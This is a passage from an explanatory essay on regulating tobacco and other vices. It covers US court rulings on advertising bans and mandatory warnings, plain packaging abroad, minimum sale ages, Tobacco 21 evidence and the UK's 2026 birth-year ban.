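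Governments could instead restrict the advertisements that appear inside the product. Tobacco offers no close parallel, because cigarette companies do not earn money by showing smokers other companies' advertisements. Social media companies mostly do, so every extra minute of use brings in revenue. If a government banned advertising to children on these services, companies would earn much less from the extra minutes children spend there and would have less reason to keep them online. A ban would do little about AI companions sold by monthly subscription, because their makers profit when users become attached enough to keep paying.

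## How US courts have treated advertising bans and mandatory warnings

The First Amendment protects commercial speech, so a ban on advertising to children inside an app would be harder to defend in court in the United States than in most other countries. Companies have used the amendment to overturn restrictions on advertising for electricity, alcohol, gambling and tobacco. It gives them less protection against laws requiring factual warnings, but American cigarette packs still carry no graphic warnings 17 years after Congress ordered them.

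### The four-step test

In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electricity companies to stop advertising that promoted electricity use. It extended the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased, and one company sued. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the ban and set out the test that US courts still apply to most restrictions on advertising.

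| Step | Question for the court | Answer in Central Hudson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the advertising concern something lawful, without misleading people? | Yes |
| 2 | Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it? | Yes: saving energy and keeping electricity rates fair |
| 3 | Does the restriction directly advance that interest? | Yes for saving energy; the link to fair rates was too speculative |
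| 4 | Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary? | No |

Advertisements that are misleading or promote illegal activities fail the first step and have no protection. For all others, the government must satisfy each remaining step. New York lost on the fourth because its ban covered every promotional advertisement, including those for heat pumps and other equipment that might have saved energy. The justices suggested that the regulator could instead require companies to include information about efficiency and cost. They cited the case that had upheld free anti-smoking messages on American television. In later cases, the Court explained that the fourth step requires a reasonable fit between the aim and the restriction, so a government need not find the mildest possible rule.

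The Court needed very little evidence at the third step. It reasoned that the company would not be fighting the ban unless advertising increased its sales. That inference is weak for products such as cigarettes, where a company may advertise mainly to win customers from its rivals.

Justice Blackmun agreed that the ban was unlawful but thought the test too lenient. He feared it would let a state ban all advertising for air conditioning if milder limits failed to stop people cooling their homes. In his view, a government that wants less air conditioning should regulate it in full view of voters rather than try to steer people by keeping information from them.

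### The argument from the greater power

Puerto Rico legalised casinos in 1948 to attract tourists, but barred them from advertising to its residents. A casino could still advertise in the *New York Times*, even if some copies reached the island. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this restriction by five votes to four in *Posadas de Puerto Rico Assoc. v. Tourism Co.* (1986).

The majority went through the four steps but deferred to the legislature at the last two. At step three, it was enough that legislators reasonably believed advertising increased gambling. The casino's owner objected that horse racing, cockfighting and the lottery could still advertise to residents. The majority replied that legislators could consider casinos more dangerous than these traditional games. At step four, the owner argued that Puerto Rico could have warned people about gambling instead, but the majority left that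 choice to the legislature. An early commentary, *Supreme Court Leading Cases*, complained that the majority had claimed to apply the Central Hudson test while "eviscerating" the compromise behind it.

The majority then offered what Berman, in *Commercial Speech and the Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine*, describes as a second and seemingly alternative justification. It reasoned that Puerto Rico's greater power to ban casinos altogether had to include the lesser power to ban their advertising. This argument is appealing if one looks at what consumers lose, since a person who enjoys roulette loses far more when the casino closes than when it stops advertising.

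Ten years later, Rhode Island used the same argument to defend a law that banned shops from advertising alcohol prices. The state had fined a shop $400 over a newspaper advertisement that gave no alcohol prices. It listed cheap peanuts, crisps and mixers, and printed the word "WOW" beside pictures of rum and vodka bottles. In *44 Liquormart, Inc. v. Rhode Island* (1996), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted against the law, though they disagreed about why.

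Justice Stevens accepted that Rhode Island's ban on advertising alcohol prices probably kept prices somewhat higher, and that higher prices probably reduced drinking somewhat. But the state had no evidence that the reduction was significant. The two shops in the case each expected to gain $100,000 a year from advertising their prices. In Central Hudson, that expectation might have counted as proof that advertising increased consumption. Stevens thought it showed only that the shops hoped to compete better for people who already drank.

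The law also failed the fourth step, because Rhode Island could have raised prices directly by taxing alcohol or setting minimum prices. Stevens added that it could have limited how much each person bought or run educational campaigns. Four other justices, led by Justice O'Connor, rested their votes on this step alone. The ruling gives states that want to reduce drinking a reason to tax alcohol, which economists tend to prefer, because a tax is much easier to defend in court than a ban on advertising prices.

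Stevens and three colleagues also rejected the argument that the greater power to ban a product's sale includes the lesser power to ban its advertising. They argued that a ban on speech is not always the smaller intrusion, because a town that prohibits bicycle lessons may restrict freedom more than one that prohibits cycling within its limits. They added that the First Amendment treats restrictions on speech as more dangerous than restrictions on conduct. They also refused to make an exception for "vice" products such as alcohol and gambling.

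In *Greater New Orleans Broadcasting Association v. United States* (1999), a majority of the Court took the same view of the greater power. Federal law barred radio and television stations from advertising private casinos, even in Louisiana, where they were legal. It allowed advertisements for state lotteries and for casinos run by Native American tribes. The government said it wanted to reduce the social costs of gambling, but the exceptions meant that a gambler put off one casino could respond to an advertisement for another. The justices unanimously struck down the ban as it applied to the Louisiana stations. The Court had excused similar exceptions in *Posadas*, an approach it has since repudiated, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

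### Limits by agreement: the 1998 tobacco settlement

Governments can avoid most of these difficulties if companies agree to stop advertising. In the mid-1990s, American states sued the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers.

The tobacco companies agreed to stop targeting young people and using cartoon characters in advertisements. They gave up billboards and advertisements on public transport, but could still put up small signs at shops. They also stopped selling clothing with cigarette brand names and paying film-makers to show their products. Each company could keep only one brand sponsorship a year, which could not involve concerts or the main team sports. The companies closed the Tobacco Institute and promised the states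 about $206 billion over 25 years, with further payments for as long as they sold cigarettes.

In return, the states dropped their existing claims and gave up similar future claims, though individual smokers could still sue. The companies also gained some protection from cheaper competitors. States passed laws requiring manufacturers outside the agreement to pay into escrow accounts according to their sales, which reduced the price advantage of staying out.

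The First Amendment limits the advertising restrictions a government can impose, but a company can agree to give up its right to advertise, much as it can promise to keep a trade secret. Because tobacco companies agreed to a nationwide ban on cigarette billboards, no judge had to decide whether the ban was more extensive than necessary. However, companies will only sign such an agreement if they fear the alternative, and the tobacco companies faced state lawsuits over years of medical bills.

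Critics call this regulation by litigation, because lawyers negotiated rules for a whole industry without any legislature debating them. The large manufacturers raised their prices by 45 cents a packet as soon as they signed the agreement, so smokers paid much of the cost. That increase probably reduced smoking, as a tax would have. But the payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, which gives states a financial interest in continued smoking.

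### Massachusetts tries to go further

When the Massachusetts attorney general, Scott Harshbarger, signed the settlement, he announced that he would issue regulations to "close holes" in it. The regulations, which appeared in January 1999, prohibited outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground and required advertisements inside shops in those areas to be at least five feet above the floor. Shops also had to keep tobacco behind the counter. Tobacco companies and retailers sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001).

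The cigarette companies did not need the First Amendment to win their challenge to the advertising restrictions. When Congress took cigarette commercials off television and radio, it also barred states from imposing their own health-based rules on cigarette advertising. This adds to Doron's evidence that the broadcast ban benefited the industry, since it came with protection from such rules in other media. Congress relaxed the restriction on states in 2009, and they may now regulate when, where and how companies advertise cigarettes, but not what the advertisements say.

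The federal law did not cover smokeless tobacco or cigars, so the Court had to apply the Central Hudson test to the restrictions on advertising them. Massachusetts assumed for the purposes of the case that the advertisements were protected, and the companies accepted that preventing children from using tobacco was a substantial interest. The parties disputed steps three and four of the test.

Massachusetts won on step three for its outdoor rule. Its evidence showed that Camel's share of the youth cigarette market rose from 4% to 13% after the brand introduced its cartoon mascot, Joe Camel, and that smokeless tobacco sales rose tenfold while companies were targeting young men. Small-cigar advertisers had also taken over the television time that cigarette companies gave up in 1971, and small-cigar sales soared until Congress extended the broadcast ban to small cigars in 1973. This evidence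 did not prove that the new rule would work, but the Court accepted studies from other places and said that it had sometimes accepted common sense.

The outdoor rule failed at step four, by five votes to four. The companies calculated that it would ban their outdoor advertising in 87% to 91% of Boston, Worcester and Springfield. Massachusetts disputed the figure, which seems to have included land where zoning rules already banned it, but conceded that the rule had a substantial reach. The reach was substantial because a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet covers about 72 acres, so the circles around just nine schools or playgrounds add up to a square mile. Such a rule might affect only a few roadside signs in the countryside but comes close to a total ban in a city.

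Harshbarger had copied the distance from an abandoned federal regulation, apparently without considering its effect in cities. His rule also covered signs of every size, signs inside a shop that were visible from the street, and spoken statements, so a shopkeeper standing outside could not answer a customer's question about cigars. The majority held that adults, who could legally buy these products, had a right to learn about them. A narrower rule could have targeted large billboards or the kinds of advertisement that studies had shown to attract children.

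The five-foot rule failed both steps. The Court noted that some children are taller than five feet and the others can look up. It upheld the requirement to keep tobacco behind the counter because the rule regulated where shops put the product, for reasons unrelated to any message, and adults could still buy it by asking. The Court also confirmed that federal law left states free to prohibit cigarette sales to minors.

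It is now hard to design an advertising ban that passes both the third and fourth steps. A narrow ban is more likely to pass the fourth, but the weak record of partial bans makes the third harder to pass. A comprehensive ban has better evidence behind it but is much harder to describe as narrow. Four justices wanted to send the outdoor rule back for more evidence about which ways of advertising it left open. Justice Thomas, by contrast, would have applied strict scrutiny to all of the advertising restrictions.

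### When the government makes companies speak

US courts often judge compulsory warnings more leniently than advertising bans, because warnings add information instead of removing it. The more lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this possibility. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because the information benefits consumers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in omitting a relevant fact.

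Under Zauderer, a government may require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's purpose and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The government doesn't have to show that the disclosure will change what people do. Companies therefore argue that a warning falls outside Zauderer because it expresses an opinion, concerns a disputed claim or takes up too much space. Social media companies could make similar arguments against warning labels on their products, whose effects researchers dispute far more than those of smoking.

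#### Cigarettes

In 2009 Congress ordered nine new warnings on cigarette packs and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add colour pictures. The warnings were to fill the top half of the front and back of each pack, and at least a fifth of each advertisement. The FDA's first set, in 2011, paired each of the nine statements with a picture and the telephone number 1-800-QUIT-NOW.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the FDA's 2011 picture warnings in 2012. The judges thought that Zauderer applied only to warnings that corrected deception, and that these pictures aimed more to provoke emotion than to convey facts. They applied Central Hudson instead, and the rule failed at the third step, which required the FDA to show that the warnings would directly advance its stated goal of reducing smoking. The FDA's own analysis predicted a fall of only 0.088%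 in the smoking rate, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the same year, another federal appeals court upheld the statute that required the warnings. The full D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that Zauderer also covers disclosures with aims other than preventing deception, but the FDA had already abandoned the 2011 pictures.

When the FDA tried again in 2020, it gave a new purpose, to improve people's understanding of the risks of smoking, and stated explicitly that the rule was not meant to reduce smoking. This made the rule much easier to defend, because a study can test whether people learn from a label far more easily than whether they smoke less because of it. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals applied Zauderer and found the new warnings "factual and uncontroversial", according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*.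 The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal.

The FDA had also rewritten the warnings to cover less familiar harms, such as bladder cancer and cataracts. It kept only two of Congress's nine statements and ended up with eleven in total. The companies argued that the FDA had no power to do this, and WLF (2026), a legal group that had supported them in court, made the same objection. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit kept the rule on hold in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) because it found that the companies were likely to be right. The statute requires each pack to carry "one of the following labels" and then lists nine. It lets the FDA "adjust" the text, but the judges did not think this could include adding new warnings.

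A federal judge in Georgia had already cancelled the whole rule in 2025 because the FDA had not disclosed important data when it asked for public comments. That judge rejected the other challenges to the FDA's authority, so the two courts disagree about the eleven warnings. The government has appealed, arguing in a January 2026 brief that the missing raw data did not justify cancelling the rule (summarised in Mealey's, *Government Says Vacatur Of Tobacco Graphic Warnings Rule Was Improper*, 2026).

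For now, American cigarette packs carry only the older text warnings. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) predicts that this will continue for the foreseeable future, and notes that graphic warnings cannot take effect until 15 months after the FDA issues the necessary regulations. The FDA could start again with Congress's nine statements and new pictures. The Fifth Circuit's 2024 ruling suggests that such a rule could survive a First Amendment challenge in that circuit, so more careful rule-making could have avoided most of the remaining obstacles.

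#### Sugary drinks

In 2015, San Francisco passed a law requiring a warning on posters and billboards for sugary drinks. The warning had to fill at least 20% of the advertisement and state that drinking beverages with added sugar contributes to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. The American Beverage Association, which represents drinks companies, sued before the law took effect.

In 2019, eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, agreed that San Francisco could not enforce its required warning on sugary drink advertisements while the case continued. The majority applied Zauderer and found the warning unduly burdensome. A study that the city's own expert had relied on indicated that a warning half the size could work, so the city could not justify taking the extra space. Two judges doubted that the warning was purely factual, because it mentioned "diabetes" without specifying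 type 2, and sugary drinks do not cause type 1.

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit did not object to the size of cigarette warnings that took up the same share of an advertisement as San Francisco's, and a much larger share of a pack. San Francisco was unlucky to have evidence against the size it chose, and a smaller, more precise warning might have survived. But the harm from sugary drinks is also harder to describe in a few words, because it depends on how much someone drinks, while "Cigarettes cause cancer" needs no such qualification.

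### Plain packaging outside the United States

Australia's plain packaging law went much further than any American warning, but Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment. Its courts recognise an implied freedom to communicate about politics, which gives cigarette branding little protection, so the tobacco companies relied on property rights. The Australian constitution allows the national government to acquire property only on "just terms", and the companies argued that the government had taken their trademarks and the surface of their packs without compensation.

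In *JT International v Commonwealth* (2012), the High Court of Australia rejected this argument by six votes to one. The judges accepted that the law severely restricted how the companies could use their trademarks. But an owner can lose the use of property without anyone else acquiring it, and the government had gained none. The court did not have to decide whether plain packs would reduce smoking or whether a milder law would have worked, the two questions that decide most American cases.

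Philip Morris also challenged Australia's plain packaging law under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. Its Hong Kong company bought the Australian business in 2011, after the government had announced plain packaging, and then demanded compensation as a foreign investor. An arbitration tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015 without considering the law itself. It found that the company had abused its rights by reorganising itself in order to bring the claim. Philip Morris separately challenged Uruguay's requirement that warnings cover 80% of each pack, and lost on the merits in 2016.

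The third challenge came from tobacco-producing countries, including Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia, which complained to the World Trade Organization that plain packaging restricted trade more than necessary. They proposed alternatives much like those the court cited in striking down Rhode Island's law: higher taxes, a higher minimum age and better public campaigns. A WTO panel rejected the complaint in 2018, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in 2020. The panel concluded that Australia's combined measures, including plain packs, were reducing tobacco use, and that the complainants had not shown that any alternative would contribute as much. The WTO placed the burden of proof on the complainants, whereas in an American speech case the government would have had to justify rejecting those alternatives.

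Canada protects commercial speech under its constitutional guarantee of free expression, and its tobacco cases began much like the American ones. In 1995 its Supreme Court struck down a nearly complete advertising ban by five votes to four, because the government had not shown that a narrower ban would be less effective. Parliament responded with a law that allowed some factual and brand advertising aimed at adults but banned advertisements that associated smoking with an attractive way of life. In 2007 the court unanimously upheld that law and a requirement that warnings cover half of each pack.

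## How minimum ages of sale work, from tobacco at 18 to a ban by birth year

A minimum age of sale regulates sales rather than speech, so companies find it much harder to challenge under the First Amendment than an advertising ban. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires its members to prohibit sales to minors but does not set an exact age, and 18 became the usual choice. *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age* (Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven countries that have reportedly adopted an age of at least 20, including Singapore, Thailand and Ethiopia. The United States raised its minimum age to 21 in December 2019. From January 2027, the United Kingdom will permanently ban shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009.

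### The duty on the seller

Most of these laws punish the shop rather than the young customer. The shop assistant has to refuse underage sales, which in practice means asking anyone who looks young for identification. Many British shops ask everyone who appears to be under 25. Inspectors make test purchases by sending in a volunteer below the legal age to ask for cigarettes. If the shop sells them, the inspectors can fine it or act against its licence.

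In 1992 the US Congress gave states a financial reason to run these tests. The Synar Amendment tied each state's federal grant for preventing and treating addiction to its enforcement of a minimum age of 18. Every year, states had to send underage testers unannounced to a random sample of shops and report how many sold to them. A state where more than 20% of shops failed could lose up to 40% of its grant. The national failure rate fell from about 40% in 1997 to around 10% in the 2010s. When Congress raised the tobacco age to 21, it also raised the age in the Synar rules and cut the maximum penalty to 10% of the grant.

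A state could therefore pass with one shop in five breaking the law. If a teenager tries five shops, the chance that at least one sells is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A teenager who finds a shop that doesn't ask for identification can also keep going back. The physician Nancy Rigotti and her colleagues saw the effects in six Massachusetts communities in the 1990s. In the three with regular test purchases, 82% of shops were refusing underage customers by the end, compared with 45% in the other three. But young smokers in the tested communities reported only a slight drop in their ability to buy cigarettes, and teenagers smoked no less.

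Many teenagers get cigarettes without going to a shop, because friends, brothers and sisters share them or buy them on request. Governments often forbid adults to buy tobacco for a child, but inspectors have no equivalent of the test purchase for a packet handed over outside a school.

### England's rise from 16 to 18

England raised its tobacco age from 16 to 18 on 1 October 2007. Early studies found an immediate fall in smoking among 16- and 17-year-olds, but could not fully separate it from the general decline in smoking. In *Long-term evaluation of the rise in legal age-of-sale of cigarettes*, Beard, Brown and colleagues (2020) used data from 252,601 people interviewed in a monthly survey between November 2006 and September 2018. They compared 16- and 17-year-olds, who could no longer legally buy tobacco, with people aged 18 to 24, who still could. This comparison helps separate the effect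 of the age change from that of England's ban on smoking in enclosed public places, which had begun three months earlier and affected both groups.

Smoking among 16- and 17-year-olds averaged 23.7% before the change and 14.8% after it. Among 18- to 24-year-olds it fell from 37.4% to 28.1%. Both rates fell by about 9 percentage points, but the proportional fall was larger in the younger group (38% against 25%). The full statistical analysis was inconclusive about current smoking, partly because the survey had reached only 455 people aged 16 or 17 before the change.

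The result was clearer for the share of people who had ever smoked for a year or more. After the change, the odds of having done so fell by about 1.0% a month among 16- and 17-year-olds and 0.7% a month among the older group, or roughly 11% and 8% a year. This suggests that raising the minimum age stopped some teenagers from starting, but it accounts for a small part of the decline in youth smoking over those years.

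### Why 21

Raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 is meant to remove legal buyers from younger teenagers' social circles, because an 18-year-old may still be at school with 15-year-olds and a 21-year-old has usually left. It also makes it harder for a 16-year-old to pass as old enough. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Tobacco 21 Laws to Reduce Underage Access*, the US Institute of Medicine predicted in 2015 that with a national age of 21, eventually 25% fewer 15- to 17-year-olds and 15% fewer 18- to 20-year-olds would start smoking, even though it was the older group that would lose the right to buy.

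Needham, a town in Massachusetts, raised its minimum age for buying tobacco in 2005, while shops in neighbouring towns still sold to 18-year-olds. *Community reductions in youth smoking after raising the minimum tobacco sales age* (Kessel Schneider, Buka and colleagues, 2015) compared Needham with surrounding communities using four surveys, each of more than 16,000 high school students. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of students who had smoked in the past month fell from 12.9% to 6.7% in Needham and from 14.8% to 12.0% elsewhere. Young smokers in Needham also became less likely to buy cigarettes in shops. There was no comparable difference in drinking, which counts against the idea that Needham's teenagers were just becoming more cautious in general.

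The Needham study covers only one town. Its first survey took place a year after the town raised the age, so it cannot show whether smoking was already falling faster there than elsewhere. Davies and colleagues placed the study in their worst category for risk of bias. Needham's advantage also shrank after five years, perhaps because few students were left to deter.

### Larger studies and smaller effects

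By late 2019, 19 states and more than 500 localities had passed Tobacco 21 laws, giving researchers many more places to compare. *Do State Tobacco 21 Laws Work?* found that the state laws reduced smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. *Estimating the Effects of Tobacco-21 on Youth Tobacco Use and Sales* (Abouk, De and Pesko, 2024) used a survey of about 50,000 school students a year and found that smoking fell by 2.1 points among students in their final year. The 1-point fall among younger students could have been chance.

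Davies and colleagues reviewed 23 studies containing 34 estimates, all from the United States. Sixteen estimates showed less smoking under the laws, 14 showed no clear effect, one showed more smoking, and three had no significance test. Studies covering many laws were more likely to find a reduction than studies of a single law (71% against 18%). Davies and colleagues suggest that the places that acted first already had little youth smoking, leaving less room for improvement.

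The reviewers considered the evidence moderately good for 18- to 20-year-olds and weak for those aged 11 to 17. This fits poorly with the argument about older friends, according to which younger teenagers should benefit most. They may benefit later, once a few year groups have grown up without an easy supply, but most studies ended too soon to tell.

The newest pooled estimate is smaller still. *Expanding the evidence base* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combined four well-designed studies of people aged 11 to 20 and found that Tobacco 21 laws lowered smoking by 1 percentage point, with a plausible range from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 0.3. Even 1 point could matter when very few teenagers smoke. Only 1.5% of American high school students smoked cigarettes in 2021, so by then no law could have lowered their rate by more than 1.5 points.

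Most of these studies relied on teenagers to report their own smoking, and a law can make them less willing to admit it. Cotti, DeCicca and Nesson (2024), in *The Effects of Tobacco 21 Laws on Smoking and Vaping*, checked for this with a survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly and took urine samples from some of them. After a state raised the age, 18- to 20-year-olds were 2.6 percentage points less likely to say that they smoked, a fall of about 14%. But in the urine samples, levels of NNAL, a chemical that the body makes only after exposure to tobacco, barely changed. People whose NNAL levels showed that they were likely to be smokers also became less likely to say that they smoked.

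Misreporting therefore probably explains some of the apparent success of Tobacco 21 laws. It is unclear how much, because the urine samples came from a much smaller group and could have missed a real fall in smoking. Levels of cotinine, which indicates nicotine from any source, including vapes, did fall.

Shop records avoid the problem of dishonest answers. Abouk and colleagues found that cigarette sales fell by 12.4% in the counties with the largest share of people under 21. However, young smokers can also buy elsewhere. Before the state laws, 89% of the 18- to 20-year-old smokers in Cotti and colleagues' data bought their own cigarettes, and the laws reduced this by about 33 percentage points. The share who bought their own cigarettes in their home state fell by 44 points, from 86% to about 42%. Some state laws exempted people who had already turned 18, but many of the remaining purchases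 must have been illegal.

Enforcement may explain some of the difference between studies. Li and colleagues cite research in which Tobacco 21 laws had no overall effect on smoking, but reduced it where states licensed shops, set penalties for violations and allowed towns to set stricter rules. In Thailand, which raised its minimum age to 20 in 2017, 38% of retailers admitted still selling to younger customers. Tobacco 21 laws also seem to work less well in places that penalise young people for buying, having or using tobacco, according to another study in Davies and colleagues' review.

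The federal law is harder to study than the state laws, because it covered the whole country at once and the pandemic began three months later. *A Rapid Evaluation of the US Federal Tobacco 21 (T21) Law* includes an estimate of 42% less smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds, but that estimate is for state laws. It came from a one-off survey, and Davies and colleagues judged it to be at serious risk of bias. Federal enforcement also started slowly. The FDA did not issue its final rule until 2024. The rule requires shops to check photo identification for every tobacco customer under 30.

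### The Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026

The United Kingdom's ban by birth year became law on 29 April 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 makes it an offence to sell anyone born after 2008 tobacco, cigarette papers or herbal products for smoking. The oldest people it covers turn 18 on the day it takes effect, so nobody loses an existing right to buy them. The minimum age then rises by a year every year. The youngest legal customer will be 21 on 1 January 2030 and 41 on 1 January 2050.

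The seller bears the main duty. In England and Wales, a court can fine a seller up to £2,500, unless the seller proves that they took all reasonable steps to avoid the offence. Local officials in England can instead offer a fixed penalty of £200, halved if the seller pays within 14 days. If someone commits a third such offence at the same shop within two years, a court can ban tobacco sales there for up to a year. The Act also provides for a system under which shops will need a licence to sell tobacco, vapes or nicotine products.

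An adult who buys tobacco for someone born on or after 1 January 2009 faces the same maximum fine as a seller. But the Act does not make it an offence for people in that group to smoke, or to buy cigarettes for themselves. A 20-year-old who is wrongly sold cigarettes in 2030 would therefore commit an offence by buying them for a friend of the same age, but not by smoking them.

Shops may find the new rule easier to apply than the old one. They only need to check whether a customer was born before a fixed date, without working out the customer's age (Department of Health and Social Care, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers*, 2026). But they will have to keep checking as the barred group grows older, and middle-aged smokers may eventually need to carry identification.

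The minimum age for buying vapes remains 18, because the government wants adult smokers to be able to switch to them. On 29 October 2026 it extended that limit to nicotine-free vapes and to products such as nicotine pouches, which shops could previously sell to children. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026), enforcement agencies are receiving up to £30 million a year until 2028/29, which will help recruit 120 apprentices.

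#### Projections and doubts

The government expects the ban to cut the share of people aged 14 and over who smoke from 12.4% in 2023 to 1.5% by 2056 and effectively zero by 2100, according to Bauld's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill*. Without the ban, the government's model puts the share at 4.9% in 2100. ASH's *Historic smokefree generation law will protect 4 million young people* reports that the government also expects the ban to prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. That is about two years' worth of smoking deaths at the current rate of around 80,000 a year given in UK Parliament's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill Impact assessment* (2024). The number is low because smoking usually kills people decades after they start, so most of the deaths prevented would otherwise have occurred late in the century or after it.

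Critics think the model exaggerates the difference the ban will make. Elks, of the TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, complains that the government assumes the long decline in smoking will stop unless it acts. In the version Bauld describes, the decline continues but slows sharply. The model assumes smoking would fall by about 0.1 percentage points a year without the ban, compared with roughly 0.8 points a year between the mid-1970s and 2022. Some slowdown is inevitable as smoking approaches zero, but this one is steep, and a faster decline would leave less for the ban to achieve. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *Why the generational ban isn't necessary* argues that smoking among young people will already have reached the government's "smoke-free" level by the time the ban starts.

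But if the critics are right, the ban also takes less away from people, because fewer of them would have wanted to smoke. In Filter's *Banning Cigarettes, Threatening Vapes*, Clive Bates, who advocates safer alternatives to smoking, raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that a ban by birth year does nothing directly for people who smoke now. They will account for nearly all smoking deaths over the next few decades.

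American experience is a guide only to the first three years, when the British age will rise from 18 to 21, and it suggests a modest reduction in smoking. The forecast of almost no smoking depends on what happens when the age passes 25 or 30, which nobody has yet observed.

### Birth-year bans elsewhere

| Place | Covers people born on or after | Who can break the law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
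| Brookline, Massachusetts | 1 January 2000 | Sellers | In force since 2021 |
| New Zealand | 1 January 2009 | Sellers and suppliers | Passed in 2022; parliament repealed it in 2024 |
| Maldives | 1 January 2007 | Sellers, buyers and users | In force since November 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 1 January 2009 | Sellers, and adults who buy for others | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New Zealand's parliament passed its birth-year ban in December 2022, along with plans to cut the number of tobacco shops by about 90% and remove most of the nicotine from cigarettes. The next government, a coalition, repealed all three measures in February 2024, before any had taken effect. Ministers said the law would encourage a black market and attract crime to the few remaining shops. The finance minister had also counted on tobacco tax revenue to help pay for tax cuts. A birth-year ban takes decades to have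 its full effect, so it has to remain law through many changes of government.

The Maldives was the first country to put a nationwide ban by birth year into effect. Its law is much stricter than the British one because it bans the people it covers, including tourists, from buying or using tobacco, as well as banning shops from selling it to them. The American finding about penalties for young people gives some reason to doubt that restricting buyers and users too will work better than targeting sellers alone.

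In March 2024, in *Six Brothers, Inc. v. Town of Brookline*, Massachusetts's highest court upheld Brookline's ban against a challenge by a group of retailers. The retailers argued that the town could not set its own rule because the state already had a minimum age of 21. They also argued that the ban violated the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection by dividing adults into two classes by date of birth. The court held that the state law left room for stricter local rules. On equal protection, it applied rational-basis review, because buying tobacco is not a fundamental right and birth date is not a category like race that requires closer scrutiny. Under that standard, it found that reducing tobacco use, especially by minors, was a sufficient reason for the ban. More than a dozen other Massachusetts communities have since adopted similar bans.

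The ruling binds only Massachusetts, and other countries may face different obstacles. Davies and colleagues note that lawyers see the European Union's tobacco directive as a possible barrier to a Danish ban, and that Malaysia's attempt had difficulties after last-minute changes to its bill.

### Lottery tickets and energy drinks

In 2021, the British government raised the minimum age for buying National Lottery tickets and scratchcards from 16 to 18, the limit that already applied to most commercial gambling. The operator stopped selling to 16- and 17-year-olds online in April, and the law changed for shops in October. Unlike tobacco sellers, gambling companies can also enforce an age limit after the sale, by refusing to pay a prize to someone underage. A 16-year-old who persuades a shop to sell a scratchcard still needs an adult to collect the winnings. Children of any age can still play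 low-stakes arcade games such as coin pushers and crane grabs.

In September 2025 the British government proposed a lower minimum age, 16, for buying energy drinks. The ban would apply to shops in England and cover drinks with more than 150 milligrams of caffeine per litre. The consultation closed on 26 November 2025. An earlier government promised the same ban in 2019 but did not introduce it. Most large supermarkets have voluntarily refused these sales since 2018, so a law would mainly affect small shops and vending machines. It would also stop supermarkets from losing young customers to competitors that still sell to them. Lithuania, Latvia and Poland already ban sales to under-18s.

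The case for an age limit on energy drinks is weaker than for one on tobacco. A small can contains about as much caffeine as a cup of coffee, which would stay on sale to children. Supporters reply that children drink energy drinks more readily than coffee, and that companies market them through sport and gaming. That makes energy drinks a reasonable priority for restriction, but it gives a teenager who likes both drinks little reason to accept the distinction.

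### Is a line by birth date fair?

Every minimum age is arbitrary near the cutoff. Some 17-year-olds have better judgement than some 19-year-olds, but shop assistants check dates of birth because they cannot test judgement. An ordinary minimum age treats people equally over their lives, because everyone waits until the same birthday. A birth-year ban treats them unequally, because someone born on 31 December 2008 will be able to buy cigarettes for life and someone born the next day never will.

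Mill's exception for children cannot justify a ban by birth year, since most of the people the ban covers will eventually be adults. Its supporters instead rely on addiction. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024) says that about 83% of smokers start in their teens, so an adult's decision to buy cigarettes often results from a choice made in adolescence. This is a good reason to keep tobacco from teenagers, but a weaker one to refuse a 35-year-old who has never smoked and wants to try a cigar. The unbiased smoker in the earlier example, with a pleasure of 30, would also lose all the benefit of smoking under the ban.

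Ending tobacco sales for everyone at once would also be unfair, because it would cut off millions of people who are already addicted. Under a ban by birth year, they can keep buying tobacco, and the people who lose that right mostly have not started smoking. If ending sales is a legitimate aim, this is probably the least painful way to do it. Anyone who rejects that aim will object to the unequal treatment as well.

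Critics also fear that tobacco will be a precedent, and some supporters hope it will. *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent* (Partridge, 2026) quotes Greg Fell, president of the Association of Directors of Public Health, who welcomed a shift "away from individual choice" and hoped for a similar change of direction on gambling and alcohol.

### Illicit supply and forbidden fruit

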